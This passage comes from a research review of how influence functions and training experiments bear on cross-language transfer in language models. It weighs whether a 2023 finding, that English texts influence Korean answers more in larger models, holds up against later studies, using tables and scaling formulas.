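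*Under the Influence* does not directly test the 2023 finding on transfer between languages. Its data are in English, and its largest model, GPT-2 medium, has about 350 million parameters. The smallest model in the 2023 study was more than twice that size and showed almost no influence between languages.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, from October 2026, reports the opposite experiment, in which the researchers removed the sentences that influence functions had ranked highest. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models of 67 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used handwritten rules to set aside the sentences that contained it, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They retrained each model from the same starting weights with the data in the same order, which keeps most of the randomness of retraining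 out of the comparison.

For every pattern in every model, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that a keyword search ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

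This is good evidence that high-scoring texts matter in real training, at least as a group. The researchers caution that it does not show the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The 2023 language result depends on the scores being accurate in size, because it rests on how strongly ten particular texts affect a translated query and how that strength changes between models. A method could rank 60,000 sentences usefully and still misjudge the size of those ten effects.

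### Can influence functions match a text to its translation?

Ren and colleagues ran a controlled cross-language test in September 2026. They took 50 school math problems and 40 biology and medicine questions in English, and translated each into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. For each English item, the method being tested ranked all the translations in the same subject, and the researchers counted how many of the top four were translations of that item.

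They tried two influence-function methods, DataInf and HyperINF, which approximate the curvature in different ways. They also tested their own score, which estimates how one training step on a text would affect another prediction, and a simple comparison of the model's internal representations. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, first for medical questions and then for math problems.

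| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 2.5 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| Similar representations | 12.5 / 8.5 | 47.5 / 37.0 | 13.1 / 15.0 |
| DataInf | 41.9 / 7.0 | 31.3 / 17.5 | 13.8 / 11.5 |
| HyperINF | 69.4 / 37.0 | 60.6 / 64.5 | 35.6 / 45.0 |
| Ren and colleagues' score | 62.5 / 60.0 | 62.5 / 93.0 | 52.5 / 74.5 |

Influence functions can detect a correspondence between languages, since HyperINF and DataInf both beat chance in every case. But their results for the same model differ widely. On the math problems with the smallest model, HyperINF found 37 percent of the translations and DataInf found 7 percent. So a weak result between languages can come from the approximation, even when the model does connect the two texts. Ren and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so we don't know where it would fall in this range.

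Their own score suggests how influence can pass between languages that share few words. One part measures direct overlap between the tokens the model is predicting. The other uses the readout, the matrix that converts the model's internal state into a value for each token. Different tokens can have related entries in this matrix, so learning to predict one can affect another. Adding this second part raised the score's accuracy on Qwen2.5 from 48.8 to 62.5 percent for the medical questions and from 44.5 to 60.0 percent for the math problems.

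The math results may overstate how well all the methods work, because a translated problem usually keeps its numerals and a method could match those. We also can't tell from the table whether matching improves with model size, because the three models come from different families or generations.

More importantly, finding a problem's translation doesn't show that a model learns from it. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on math problems that their score selected and got slightly better results than with a random selection, but those problems were in English. They did not test whether training a model on the Korean version of a problem improved its English answer.

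## Does other evidence show transfer between languages growing with model size?

None of the studies below directly checked the 2023 result by scoring the same English texts on translated queries in new models of several sizes. The closest evidence on size comes from ATLAS, a set of training experiments in which languages helped each other slightly more, and hindered each other less, as models grew. Most of the other studies examined transfer at a single model size.

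### Influence scores in two larger models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied EK-FAC to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that were pretrained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They were mainly studying reasoning, but they also found influence between languages on the factual questions.

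For a question about the tallest mountain in the world, the influential documents included a Portuguese news report about a 19-year-old American who had climbed Everest, which it described as the world's highest mountain. For a question about the capital of Belgium, they included a French article on the country's political divisions that refers to Brussels as the bilingual capital. The questions were in English, so the influence ran from other languages to English, the reverse of the 2023 experiment.

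Ruis and colleagues found answers in non-English documents 8 times for the smaller model and 4 times for the larger one, but they attach no meaning to this difference. They found such documents only when a keyword matched, so they probably missed most of them. The two models also answered partly different questions, and the larger model's were more obscure. Answers in any language appeared half as often for the larger model (15 times, compared with 30 for the smaller one). If these totals include the non-English cases, those cases make up about 27 percent of the total for each model.

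The keyword search also favored documents that share words with the English answer. The Portuguese report contains "Everest", "Nepal" and "Tibet", so matching tokens could explain some of its influence. A Korean report would have been a stronger test of shared representations.

Ruis and colleagues also tested whether removing high-scoring examples affects a model when it is retrained. They fine-tuned models on three English datasets, removed the highest-scoring examples, and repeated the fine-tuning five times. They compared EK-FAC with random removal and with TracIn, an older method that in this setup amounts to a plain dot product of gradients. The table gives the results for the largest number of examples removed. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

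| Method of choosing examples | GPT-2 (124M), perplexity on WikiText-2 | 7B model, accuracy on DROP | 7B model, accuracy on RACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 22.15 | 57% | 81% |
| TracIn | 22.45 | 43% | 79% |
| EK-FAC | 23.05 | 38% | 74% |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC chose did the most damage in all three cases. Its lead over TracIn on DROP, a reading comprehension test, was small, though, and disappeared when the team removed 1,000 examples instead of 2,000. The results support using EK-FAC to rank examples for a model much larger than the smallest one from 2023. But the check used fine-tuning data, and the team thought a similar test on pretraining data would be extremely expensive for a 7-billion-parameter model.

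*How do languages influence each other?*, a 2023 study of multilingual fine-tuning, also used TracIn. It did not compare model sizes, so it has little bearing on whether transfer between languages grows with model size.

### Training on two languages at once

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured transfer by training models instead of estimating influence. Their 774 experiments covered models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how a source language affects a target language, they trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of both. They then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to match the other model's loss on the target language:

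$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of tokens the single-language model had seen, and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the total number the bilingual model needed. Half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the target language, so a score of 0 means it needed as much target-language text as the single-language model did.

Suppose the single-language model has trained on 42 billion tokens, the reference point for the main results. If the bilingual model catches up after 76 billion tokens, only 38 billion of them were in the target language, and the score is about 0.19. If it takes 96 billion, 48 billion of them were in the target language, so the second language has slowed it down and the score is about −0.29.

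Transfer depended heavily on how similar the languages were. In models with 2 billion parameters, the mean score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less. The negative scores mean that the typical pair interfered with each other even when they shared a script. The clearest gains came from close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese, but English was also among the five most helpful source languages for 19 of 30 targets.

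Most of these scores are estimates. Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models for every pairing of ten languages, not including Korean or Turkish. They predicted the remaining scores from how a multilingual model changed when they trained it further on one language. In cross-validation, the predictions explained 85 percent of the variation in the measured scores.

The team trained models of different sizes on 15 language pairs. Where two languages helped each other, the benefit rose modestly as models grew. Where they interfered, the score moved closer to zero. The team plots these trends without giving figures, so we know their direction but not their size.

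The rise in positive scores is better evidence for growing transfer than the fall in interference, because it means that text in one language replaces more of the text the larger model would need in the other. Falling interference can be explained more simply, since two languages share a model's limited capacity and a larger model has more room for both, even if it learns them separately. English to Chinese was one of the pairs that interfered. English and Korean also differ in script and family, so they may well behave more like English and Chinese than like Spanish and Portuguese.

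This is compatible with the 2023 result, because an influence score estimates the effect of adding one more text, not the effect of half the training data. An English chemistry text could help a model answer a question about water in Korean even if a large amount of English slows its overall progress in Korean.

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on up to 50 languages and fitted a formula for the loss on each:

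$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the target language. Quadrupling $K$ raises the middle term by about 16 percent, because the languages share a limited model, and lowers the last term by about 5 percent, because of transfer between them. By this formula, a developer could serve four times as many languages equally well with 1.4 times the parameters and 32 percent less text per language.

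The formula fits well, but it cannot show that transfer grows with model size, because its term for the benefit of transfer does not contain $N$. In the formula, a larger model only reduces the harm from crowding.

### Is English a special case?

*ATLAS* leaves some doubt about how much transfer from English depends on similarity between the languages. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages. English helped languages from many families, and replacing it with a widely used language from the target's own family did not consistently work better.

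Transfer also depends on direction. Across all language pairs in *ATLAS*, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the other helped it (correlation −0.11). The 2023 finding may therefore not hold in reverse.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained bilingual GPT-2 models on one of 15 first languages, with English as the second, and varied when English entered training. To test grammar, they placed a translation in the first language before an English sentence. Influence ran in both directions but was much weaker when the target was the dominant language. If English dominated the 2023 models' training data, as it probably did, the 2023 experiment tested the direction in which influence is stronger.

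Korean and Turkish were among the three languages in this set furthest from English in syntax. The closer the first language was to English, the more its grammar helped, especially when the model had trained on it for longer before training on English.

Issam and colleagues also found that this influence came through attention in the later layers rather than the MLP layers. The 2023 scores cover only MLP weights, so they could leave out part of the transfer, although attention may matter less when the prompt contains no translation.

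### Small models can share representations too

Even small models can share representations between languages. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million parameters, about 400 times fewer than the smallest model in Grosse et al. (2023). The training data stated, in two artificial languages, where and when invented people were born and died. Each language had its own sentence templates and vocabulary, but names, cities and years were the same in both.

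The models learned some facts in both languages and others in only one. They recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, their accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

Models did well across languages only if, early in training, they began to represent the same fact similarly in both languages. The team compared the similarity of representations between languages with the similarity within one language. This measure correlated with accuracy across languages at 0.97 when they used activations and 0.94 when they used gradients. The gradient correlation helps in interpreting the 2023 experiment, because influence scores also compare gradients. Among these small models, at least, the ones with more similar gradients across languages also transferred facts better.

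The representations tended to stay separate instead of merging when the language was easy to recognize and helped the model guess the answer. For example, a Spanish text is more likely than a German one to name a Spanish city, so the language is a clue. When Blum and colleagues evened out how often each answer appeared in the two languages, transfer improved even though no more facts appeared in both. It also improved when they split the text into characters instead of words, which made the languages harder to tell apart.

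These results make it less likely that the number of parameters alone kept English from influencing Korean in the smallest 2023 model. A model of that size might have shown this influence with a different mix of training data. But learning real languages takes far more capacity than learning a few sentence templates, so we cannot conclude that 810 million parameters were enough.

Some evidence also suggests that larger models don't always transfer more. Blum and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which larger models were not necessarily more consistent when answering the same factual question in different languages. Qi and colleagues suggested this was because larger models had larger vocabularies. Blum and colleagues repeated part of that analysis on four newer models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters. They found that consistency with English was higher for languages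 whose vocabulary overlapped more with that of English, with an average correlation of 0.69.

Consistency between languages is a harder test than influence, because English text can make the correct Korean answer more likely without making it the model's first choice. Influence between languages could therefore grow with model size while many answers still differ between languages.

The amount of training may also matter. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model as it learned nine languages. When they asked it to translate single words, it mostly copied words from the prompt at first. After about 11 billion tokens of training, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and it copied less from then on.

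This resembles the change from shared words to shared themes that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models. Larger models may get through the copying stage on less text. If so, a small model with weak transfer might improve with more training. Körner and colleagues studied only one model size, so their experiment cannot test this.

### Translating is different from understanding

The answer also depends on what counts as transfer. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either French, German or Spanish, then trained new models without the roughly 2 percent of documents that mixed languages. The average BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, fell from 22.3 to 9.8.

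Most of the drop in the score came from removing parallel documents, which contain a text and its translation. These made up only 14 percent of the mixed-language documents, but restoring them raised the score to 20.2. Restoring documents that switch between languages without translating raised it only to 12.4.

Other abilities depended much less on mixed-language text. Shao and colleagues describe question answering across languages as stable, though their detailed results show that it fell by about 10 percent on average. Scores on understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4 percent. They found that the models had mainly lost the match between individual words in different languages, while sentences with the same meaning still had similar representations.

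English texts might therefore influence answers in another language even if a model has seen few translations, so the 2023 result is less likely to have depended entirely on bilingual web pages. However, French, German and Spanish share an alphabet and many words with English, and transfer between English and Korean may depend more on translations. The question-answering tests also put the relevant passage in the prompt, so they measured reading across languages, not recall of facts learned in training.

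A newer benchmark has the same limitation by design. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. They chose facts from after each model's training data ended. When only the non-English article contained the answer, three open 8-billion-parameter models did 12 to 18 percentage points better if the question was in that article's language.

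The closed models showed little or no such difference. They may be larger than the open ones, but they were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Do small and large models respond to data in the same way?

*Small-to-Large Generalization* appears to conflict with the 2023 result that English texts influence Korean answers mainly in larger models. The paper found that the choice of training data usually had highly correlated effects on the predictions of small and large language models. This was often true even when the small model did no better than random guessing.

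A correlation does not measure how large the effects are. Suppose three collections of English text raise the log-probability of a Korean answer by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 in a small model, and by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a large one. The effects in the two models correlate perfectly, although they are a hundred times larger in the large model. In the 2023 experiment, the strength of influence changed with model size, which can happen while the order of the collections stays the same.

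The correlation is harder to reconcile with the finding that the ranking of influential texts changes with model size, with texts that share a query's words at the top for small models and texts that share its theme at the top for large ones. The results may differ because *Small-to-Large Generalization* compared whole training datasets, whereas Grosse and colleagues ranked 512-token passages. A large collection of text about computers, for instance, will contain both matching phrases and related themes, so it could help models of every size even if they learn from different passages.

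The study also found that small and large models' predictions correlated much less for some training datasets. Datasets that differ mainly in their mix of languages could be among these exceptions, particularly if small models handle languages separately and large ones do not.
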